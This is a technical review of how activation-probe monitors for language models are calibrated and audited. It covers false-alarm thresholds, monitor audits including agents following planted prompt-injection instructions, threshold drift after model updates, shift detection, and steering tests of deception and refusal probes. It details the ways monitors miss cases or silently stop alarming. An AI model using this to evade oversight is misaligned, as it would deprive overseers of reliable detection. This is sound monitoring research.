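If the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps (*p* = 5%) and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Stopping the agent at each alarm would therefore interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. To reduce that to 5%, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

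Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If a monitor responds to something that stays in its input throughout the task, such as the system prompt, it may flag every step or none, and the false alarm rate per task is then close to 5%. If no task ever has more than one false alarm, the rate for ten steps is 50%. Gao points out that the rate per step doesn't determine where a monitor falls between these limits, however many steps the test includes. To find out, the operator has to group the steps by task and count the tasks with at least one false alarm.

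*Telling FIBS* compared sabotage probes at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. For an innocent task of 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and would be about 40% if the steps were independent. Longer tasks also give a monitor more chances to catch real sabotage, so the researcher needs to recalculate both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for whole tasks.

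### Fixing a threshold on a calibration set

Once the operator has chosen the unit, they usually pick the threshold that gives the permitted false-positive rate on a calibration set. The true rate can still exceed the permitted one. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each and used each one to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. The others were too low because the benign examples in their samples happened to score slightly lower than usual. Setting the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

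To be more confident, the operator has to leave a margin. The method that Tong and colleagues propose works as follows for a limit of 5% and a confidence of 95%:

1. Set aside benign cases that played no part in training the monitor, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, and consider each one as a threshold. The monitor will raise an alarm only for scores above the threshold.
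3. For each candidate, calculate the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5%.
4. Choose the lowest candidate for which that chance is at most 5%.

The highest score in the set is the safest candidate. It fails only if none of the calibration cases came from the top 5% of benign scores. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside that top group, so with *n* independent cases the chance of failure is 0.95^*n*. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the operator needs at least 59. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the general formula, *n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the false-positive limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, the minimum rises quickly as the limit falls:

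| False-positive limit | Fewest benign cases that can support it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These minimums let the operator set a threshold, but it may not be useful. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest benign score, and a single odd example can push it above the scores of most harmful requests. With 372 cases, the operator can use the twelfth-highest score instead and still meet the 5% limit.

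The cases used to set the threshold must also be independent and truly benign. Ten runs of the same task count as one case. Ordinary traffic can supply 30,000 requests, but if 1 in 10,000 is harmful, about three of them will be. A good monitor scores those three highest, so a developer who assumes that all the traffic is benign will set the threshold too high to catch similar requests. Someone should read the top-scoring requests before the developer sets the threshold.

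The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same population as the calibration set. It may fail if users start asking about different things or the developer updates the model.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied this method to monitors in four settings. In the first, the monitor detects high-stakes requests, using data from McKenzie's team. In the second, it predicts whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request. The third uses tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B reads tool output containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task.

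For each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation monitor and one that combined the two. The table gives the combined monitor's results, plus a row for an AgentDojo monitor that averages the activations over the whole request. The limits on the false positive rate are 5% and 10%, each with 95% confidence.

| Setting | Benign calibration cases | AUC | Caught at 5% limit (actual false-positive rate) | Caught at 10% limit (actual false-positive rate) |
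|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals are useful, but they miss about a third of the cases when allowed to flag at most 5% of benign requests. Some of the high-stakes monitor's misses may reflect its small calibration set rather than poor ranking. With only 69 calibration cases, Gao had to use the highest benign score as the threshold, and the monitor flagged just 0.7% of benign requests. The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration cases, so poor ranking is a better explanation for its misses. Even when Gao set the 5% threshold without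 the safety margin, the activation monitor caught only 74.8% of refusals.

In the high-stakes results, a small difference in AUC also came with a large difference in detection. The text monitor's AUC was 0.940, less than 0.02 below the combined monitor's, but at the 5% limit it caught 37.7% of high-stakes requests, while the combined monitor caught 64.2%. The activations therefore added a lot in the range that an operator would use. They also added about 11 percentage points for refusals at that limit, but nothing measurable on AgentDojo.

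In the AgentDojo test, Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe runs. The averaged-activation monitor had an AUC of 0.922 for ranking individual runs, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. A bad threshold doesn't fully explain this gap, because the AUC is calculated over runs and the detection rate over cases. The gap still shows that a per-run AUC reveals little about an alarm that operates per case. Detection also depended heavily on the number of runs. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases when Gao used only the first run, but 2 of 38 when all ten counted.

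The thresholds for the 10% limit failed in the opposite direction, producing false alarms in 18.7% of benign cases for the main activation monitor and 20.0% for the combined one. Gao calculates that the activation monitor would have had only a 0.17% chance of doing so badly if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population. The two sets used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to undermine the guarantee. Errors also clustered by type of task. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

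ST-WebAgentBench had 23 benign calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false-positive rate to even 10%. The method therefore sets no threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, because reporting a false-positive rate of 0% would make it look like a success.

None of the four settings met Gao's standard for a valid alarm, which included catching at least 80% of positives at both limits. Gao chose the 80% threshold for this project, and an operator with no other safeguard might still want a monitor that catches 64%. The audit has a single author, at Alibaba Cloud, and its samples are small. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 9%, and Gao had planned for at least 40 cases. The AgentDojo test covers one type of attack, and both agent tests use one layer of one model. Gao had seen earlier results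 on the other two benchmarks before analysing them. Because the four settings are not a random sample, they show that a monitor with a high AUC can fail in several ways, but not how often monitors fail in practice.

### What AUC is good for

Researchers often have to compare instruments before anyone knows where they will be used, how much harm a false alarm will do or how rare the target is. AUC lets them do this without choosing a threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robots that handle objects, notes that studies of failure detectors frequently report AUC for this reason. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes, so researchers can directly compare a probe whose scores run from 0 to 1 with a model judge that gives marks out of 100.

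AUC also uses a small test set efficiently, because every positive and every negative contributes to the score. It is therefore a sensible way to choose between layers or training sets early in a project, when the developer has perhaps 100 examples of each kind. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to switch on an alarm.

### Measuring only the low false-positive range

An auditor can instead calculate the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as false-positive rates from 0 to 5%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average true-positive rate within it, called the normalised partial AUC. Of the two invented monitors at the start, the one with an AUC of 0.94 scores 0 on this measure and the one with an AUC of 0.75 scores about 0.51, so the monitor that is more useful to the operator now ranks higher. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area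 Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives a similar example and trains classifiers to maximise partial AUC directly.

Gao tried this on the refusal data. Training the monitor for false-positive rates from 0 to 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised the share of refusals caught at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit caught only 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao had already seen the test results by then and treats the experiment as exploratory.

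Partial AUC is less stable than full AUC because it depends on fewer examples. If a test set has 200 benign requests, only the ten with the highest scores affect the range of false positive rates from 0 to 5%, so a few unusual requests can change the result considerably. In *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015) give a perceived loss of efficiency as one reason researchers don't use partial AUC more.

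That loss can be worth accepting if two instruments differ mainly in the range that matters. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study that compared a computer system with radiologists at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours. Their full AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the computer was significantly better (p = 0.03) at true-positive rates above 90%. In the simulations in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021), tests based on partial AUC also detected differences more often than tests based on full AUC, once the samples were large enough. In that paper's medical example, the strength of the evidence varied substantially with the range, so the paper recommends choosing the range in advance. Otherwise, a developer could try several ranges and report the most flattering result.

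The true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate is easier to interpret than AUC because it describes a single operating point. *PSA*, a forum post on detecting misaligned models, recommends reporting it at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. These axes spread out the low false-positive rates, which are squeezed against the left edge of an ordinary plot.

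The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate has two sources of sampling error. If a monitor catches 70 of 100 harmful examples, the 95% interval for its true-positive rate runs from about 60% to 79%, even if the threshold is exactly right. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the few benign examples with the highest scores. In a test set of 1,000 benign examples, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so replacing a single example could move the threshold enough to change the reported true-positive rate greatly.

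## Whether readings stay stable when the model or its inputs change

A probe always gives the same score to the same activation, but the same prompt can produce different activations. They change slightly when an operator changes how it runs the model, and can change a great deal when it replaces the model. The prompts users send also change over time. After any of these changes, a threshold that worked when the operator set it may no longer work.

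### The same model run twice

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. On the chips that run language models, the order often depends on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. A prompt's activations can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

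Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this matters for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The tests used batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts and three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. Khatri trained 768 probes, each with one batch size and format, and applied them unchanged with the others. The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example differed between two runs:

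| Token the probe reads | All examples | Replies that matched in both runs | Replies that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th of the reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th of the reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone almost never changed a verdict. It mattered mainly when it changed the reply, which happens when two candidate tokens are so close in probability that a tiny difference changes which one is chosen. In the coarser 16-bit format, a different batch size changed the first token of the reply in 2.1% of cases and the 20th token in 25%. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

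Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because some verdicts become correct while others become wrong. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. An auditor should therefore compare verdicts example by example. Khatri tested probes that classify film reviews and spam messages, and expects safety probes with low false-positive rates to be more sensitive to this variation. An operator can remove some of it by running each finished reply through the model again, with fixed settings, before applying the probe.

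One configuration, Gemma in the other 16-bit format, failed completely. Its activations exceeded the format's range at three of the four layers tested, and the computer recorded them as "not a number". Under standard computer arithmetic, that value is never greater than a threshold, so a simple monitor would stop raising alarms without any sign of trouble. The software should report an error instead.

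### Duan's test of frozen probes

Developers also change their models deliberately. They may quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or fine-tune it on new data. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then froze them and tested them after up to twelve kinds of update. Duan judged the results by three criteria:

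- A probe is eligible for the test if its AUC before the update is at least 0.75.
- It suffers a "big drop" if its AUC falls by at least 0.05.
- It fails operationally if its AUC ends below 0.70.

Quantisation caused a big drop in 1.9% of 840 tests and no operational failures. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused a big drop in 43% of tests, and LoRA on a quantised model caused one in 54%. About 14% of the fine-tuning tests ended in operational failure. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

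The information the probes relied on was usually still present in the updated model. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on that model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired frozen probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

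### How a threshold fails while AUC stays the same

Duan's criteria depend on AUC, so they can miss an update that makes the existing threshold unsuitable. Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 100 benign prompts and four harmful ones, and flags every prompt that scores above 2.0. The table shows what happens if an update raises or lowers every score by 0.5. It omits 95 benign prompts, all of which scored below 1.0 before the update.

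| | Before | Every score up 0.5 | Every score down 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest benign scores | 2.1, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.2 | 2.6, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 1.7 | 1.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.7 |
| Harmful scores | 3.0, 2.4, 1.9, 1.4 | 3.5, 2.9, 2.4, 1.9 | 2.5, 1.9, 1.4, 0.9 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

Neither shift changes how the prompts rank by score, so AUC stays the same. But the upward shift pushes three more benign prompts over the threshold, and the downward shift halves the number of harmful prompts the monitor catches.

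Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same pattern in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds. They then replaced the model with a related public one and measured the error rates again. They made 18 comparisons, in two phases of nine, using 16 updates.

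In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, with the version that follows instructions. AUC changed by 0.0058 in that comparison and by no more in any other. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

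| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a later training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

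The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so the first ratio is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01. The last two rows use a different data set from the others. In the last row, the monitor lost half its detections although its AUC barely changed. False alarms also became rarer, so an operator who tracked only those might have mistaken the update for an improvement.

The study shows that thresholds can fail this way, but gives only a rough idea of how often they do. The updates in the first phase were chosen without a recorded rule, and all of them started from base models. Both models also received plain text without the usual chat formatting. The second phase is closer to ordinary practice because most of its updates replaced one chat model with another, but both of its large increases in false-positive rate came with a change in formatting. When the probes read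 the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, those increases disappeared and two more false-positive rates fell by at least half. No model had more than nine billion parameters.

AUC can also fall after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA and found a median fall of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Their data and model both differed from Duan's, and they can't say which explains the gap. An operator should check both the ranking and the threshold.

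### A model of the change, and a check without labels

An update can also spread the scores out or bring them closer together. Shire and Kim therefore describe it by two quantities, or moments: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Their model estimates each prompt's new score as

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2, and the threshold is 2.33. A benign prompt that scored 1.6 should now score 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, which puts it over the threshold. The shift in the mean alone would have taken it only to 2.1.

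The second phase tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. The model estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only a shift. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly changed, those figures fell to 77.3% and 40.9%. The model needs the updated model's scores, so it can explain a change after the fact but not forecast it.

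The same two moments give a check that an operator can run after each update:

1. Keep the benign prompts that set the threshold, with their scores.
2. Run them through the updated model and score them with the frozen probe.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the old scores and of the new ones.
4. Assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and calculate the share of each that lies above the threshold.
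5. Raise an alarm if the share has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half.

In the example, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, so the check raises an alarm. Shire and Kim tested the check against three alternatives on 156 combinations of comparison and layer from the first phase. They counted a change as damaging if it at least doubled the false-positive rate on other benign prompts or cut it by at least half.

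| Check | Damaging changes flagged | Other changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference between old and new scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count did about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a bell curve, so most operators could use it. Neither method can detect an update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. To detect such an update, the operator also has to keep some labelled harmful prompts and rescore them.

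### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores, without changing the probe or labeling anything. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest increase, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it but with 15 times the false alarms, and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to represent current benign traffic, and a simple reset lacks the safety margin that the method from Tong's team provides.

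Duan's repair solves a different problem. When Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones, AUC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons with one type of map and in six with another. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to measure the false-positive rate and may need to reset the threshold.

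### When the traffic changes

A threshold can become unreliable when users submit a different kind of text, even if the model stays the same. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. Its average score on clean text ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for maths problems. Text containing a trigger scored far below both, so the detector could still tell the two apart, but a threshold chosen on maths problems could be badly wrong for summaries.

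Some operators watch for such changes with a shift detector, which compares recent scores with a saved reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible score, the detector compares the share of recent scores at or below it with the share of reference scores at or below it, then reports the largest gap. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the largest gap is at least 0.30. The detector raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a limit chosen from runs on benign prompts.

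Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers. Each test began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks. In 86.8% of tests, the detector raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. When it compared the latest 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

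These alarms don't show that the classifiers had become less accurate. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have started giving higher scores and set off the detector. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier can also lose accuracy without setting off the detector. If a new kind of attack gets the same scores as benign requests, the classifier misses every example and the detector finds no change in the scores.

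*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, proves that a shift's effect on accuracy depends only on how much of the data moves to regions where the model makes mistakes. No statistic computed without labels can measure this. Suppose a classifier receives only English requests and gets 2% of them wrong. Its error rate is also 2% on requests containing code, but 30% on requests in Bengali. If a fifth of the traffic changes to code, the overall error rate stays at 2%, but if a fifth changes to Bengali, it rises to 7.6%. The classifier's scores could change by the same amount in both cases.

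*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it causes too large a rise in the model's expected loss, which is the average penalty for its errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms when performance hasn't deteriorated. Leong found that one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when benign traffic came from a mixture of sources, including code and creative writing. Using representative traffic to choose a new threshold reduced the rate to 2.6%.

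Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce these false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* added a test of the model's confidence, which raised the average share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm from 0.50 to 0.83. But if the model is overconfident, this test would also suppress true alarms, and the safety classifiers that Chegini's team trained to reason were often confident when wrong.

A shift alarm is a reason to label some of the new traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful requests about 90% of the time. The operator can use such a sample to check whether the false-positive rate has changed, but needs new harmful examples from another source, such as attacks written by testers, to measure detection.

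### When to repeat an audit

The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New hardware, batch size or number format | Verdicts on the same stored prompts before and after, compared one by one |
| Quantisation | The same, plus the false-positive rate, since Duan's reassuring results concern AUC |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | AUC, and both error rates at the threshold in use |
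| New system prompt or chat format | Both error rates, using the new format |
| New product, language or group of users, or a shift alarm | Both error rates on labelled examples from the new traffic |
| New target for the false-positive rate | Both error rates at the new threshold |

Even a short fine-tuning run justifies a new audit. Shire and Kim found that after 25 training steps on a safety data set, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Longer training did not produce larger errors, so the length of a run is a poor predictor of the error, though they trained each model only once.

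A new model version also calls for new tests of rival concepts, because von Klinski's team found that probes built the same way can pass on one model and fail on another. A developer with many probes may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by risk, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, choosing them by this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. On a model left out of its training data, the predictor ranked probes only slightly better than a table of past averages did.

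## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Duan's retrained probes showed that information can survive an update to the model, but not that the model uses it. An activation carries a great deal of information about the prompt, and later layers may leave much of it unused. A probe's accuracy, however stable, isn't enough to support a developer's claim that the probe reads the model's reasons for acting.

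### Decoding, use and direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, along which its score rises fastest. A developer who finds such a direction might make three claims. The weakest is that a classifier can decode the property the probe is meant to detect from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the property to produce its response. The strongest is that the model does so through the direction the probe found.

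A high score on held-out examples supports only the claim about decoding. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this to the way people build probes:

1. The builder trains the probe after the model is finished, on activations the model has already computed.
2. The probe's accuracy depends only on those activations and the labels. Nothing that the later layers do enters the calculation.
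3. Suppose a second model had the same activations at that layer, but its later layers ignored the property. The probe would score exactly the same on both models.
4. The score therefore can't show whether the later layers use the property.

Step 3 is weaker if the labels record the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refused, because the two models might behave differently. A high score would show that the activations correlate with the behaviour, but something in the prompt could still cause both.

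Belinkov also describes experiments with training data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the models had no reason to learn it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. A model can also fail to use information that would help it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that probes scored about 0.98 on questions about which of two things causes the other, more than 0.40 above the models' own yes-or-no answers.

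### Removing the direction and adding it

To test whether the model uses something, a researcher has to change the activations while the model is running. One method, called ablation, removes the probe's direction:

1. Divide the probe's weights by their overall length, which gives a direction *u* of length 1.
2. At the layer the probe reads, calculate *u* · *x*, which is how far the activation *x* extends along that direction.
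3. Subtract that part, so the activation becomes *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*. The probe now gives every input the same score.
4. Let the model finish its computation, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

If the behaviour becomes much rarer, it seems to have depended on something along that direction, which is evidence of necessity. The other method, steering, replaces *x* with *x* + α*u*, where α sets the strength of the change. If the behaviour then appears where it otherwise wouldn't, that is evidence of sufficiency.

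The two tests can disagree. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are equal for every ordinary prompt. The model refuses a request if *a* is above 0 and ignores *b*. A probe has learned the score 0.2*a* + 0.98*b*, which separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

| Request | *a* | *b* | Probe's score | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 1.18 | Yes |
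| Harmful, direction removed | 0.76 | −0.16 | 0 | Yes |
| Harmless | −1 | −1 | −1.18 | No |
| Harmless, steered with α = 10 | 1 | 8.8 | 8.82 | Yes |

Steering along the probe's direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, even though the probe relies almost entirely on a number the model doesn't use. The direction overlaps slightly with what the model does use, so steering strongly enough still causes a refusal. Removing the direction reveals the mismatch, because *a* stays above 0 and the model still refuses.

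*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a more general version of this. Adding a small multiple α of a direction *v* to an activation changes the model's output by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0, adding *v*₀ to *v* doesn't change this effect. Many directions therefore steer equally well, and you can't identify a unique one from successful steering. In the paper's experiments, two methods of finding a direction for sentiment in a Llama model gave directions more than 120 degrees apart, with similar effects. Two directions that barely affect the model would also have similar effects, so this comparison is convincing only if both clearly do more than no steering.

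Removing a direction can also give misleading results, because the model may store the same information in several places or rebuild it in later layers. If the behaviour persists, the model doesn't need that direction at that layer, but it may still use the property.

### Controls for both tests

Any large enough disturbance can change what a model does, so a researcher should compare the effect with several controls:

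| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with a change of the same size | Whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| A direction at right angles to the probe's | Whether the behaviour changes even when the probe's score doesn't |
| The same direction at another layer | Whether the effect depends on where the probe reads |
| Several strengths, both positive and negative | Whether the behaviour rises and falls with the push |
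| Neutral text, or the format of the answers | Whether the change has damaged the model in general |

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows why the random direction matters. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know", keeping the side effect on neutral sentences the same for every direction. On questions that a model had got wrong but could answer correctly on another attempt, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors, depending on the model. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the corrections can't be taken as evidence of recovered knowledge. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

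A different effect held up against the same control. On wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removal and steering both worked on its directions for moral concepts, but calls the results preliminary because it did not compare them with random directions.

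A random direction is still easy to beat. In a model with 5,376 numbers per activation, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the one the model uses. The probe in the worked example, with an overlap of 0.2, would beat it. A direction learned for an unrelated concept is a harder test.

Comparing layers matters because a probe may work at many layers while the model responds to changes at only a few. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the Chameleon 7B model was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but intervening had its largest effect at one of them. The probe was perfectly accurate at that layer, but its accuracy was also high at others, so accuracy alone couldn't have identified the layer.

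Null results need checking as well. Jayabahu took a model that lied to every rival and steered it along the direction of the probe that ranked the truth perfectly. At small strengths, the model still lied in all 1,000 trials. Because it already lied every time before steering, the test could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

### What the tests have found

Peer-reviewed studies that predate current safety probes reached different conclusions. Belinkov describes one by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal state. This improved the model's subject-verb agreement, so they concluded that probes can find features a model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained probes for properties such as parts of speech and removed the directions the probes found. Removing a property that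 probes could read accurately didn't always hurt the model's performance much, so they concluded that probes don't always find features the model uses. Both conclusions can be true, so each probe needs its own test.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and by how much the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

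Removing features from both rankings changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model continued to give valid answers throughout, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the changes.

Part of this difference arises because the team chose the features that appear in both rankings partly for their effect on the answer. The random features are also a weak control, because few features are active at once and removing an inactive one does nothing. But neither problem affects the small overlap between the rankings, which suggests that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

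Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. The features affected which word the model gave but didn't control whether it lied.

Weak steering doesn't prove that a probe is reading something irrelevant. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

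Here Δμ is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A large λ removes the effect of that variation, so *w* points along Δμ. For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probes accounted for the variation and had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best with directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ, although for sentiment the two were about equal.

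For example, suppose one number in an activation is a signal plus noise, and another is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a perfect probe, but the second number alone carries no information about the signal. Steering along the probe's direction therefore also changes a number unrelated to the property. An auditor whose probe steers badly should try Δμ before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

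In 2026, two individual researchers proposed in informal posts that developers run these tests routinely. One wrote an audit program that reports a causal result only if the steering changed the activations and the controls had some effect. That researcher's own probe, meant to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it, had an AUC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt reduced the AUC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length reduced it to 0.88. Steering with the probe's direction worked no better than steering with a random one, but the behaviour was so rare that the researcher called the result inconclusive.

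The same audit found evidence that the model uses a direction associated with refusal. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by 2 points. For Goldowsky-Dill's deception probe, the researcher found no published test of causation and recorded the evidence as insufficient.

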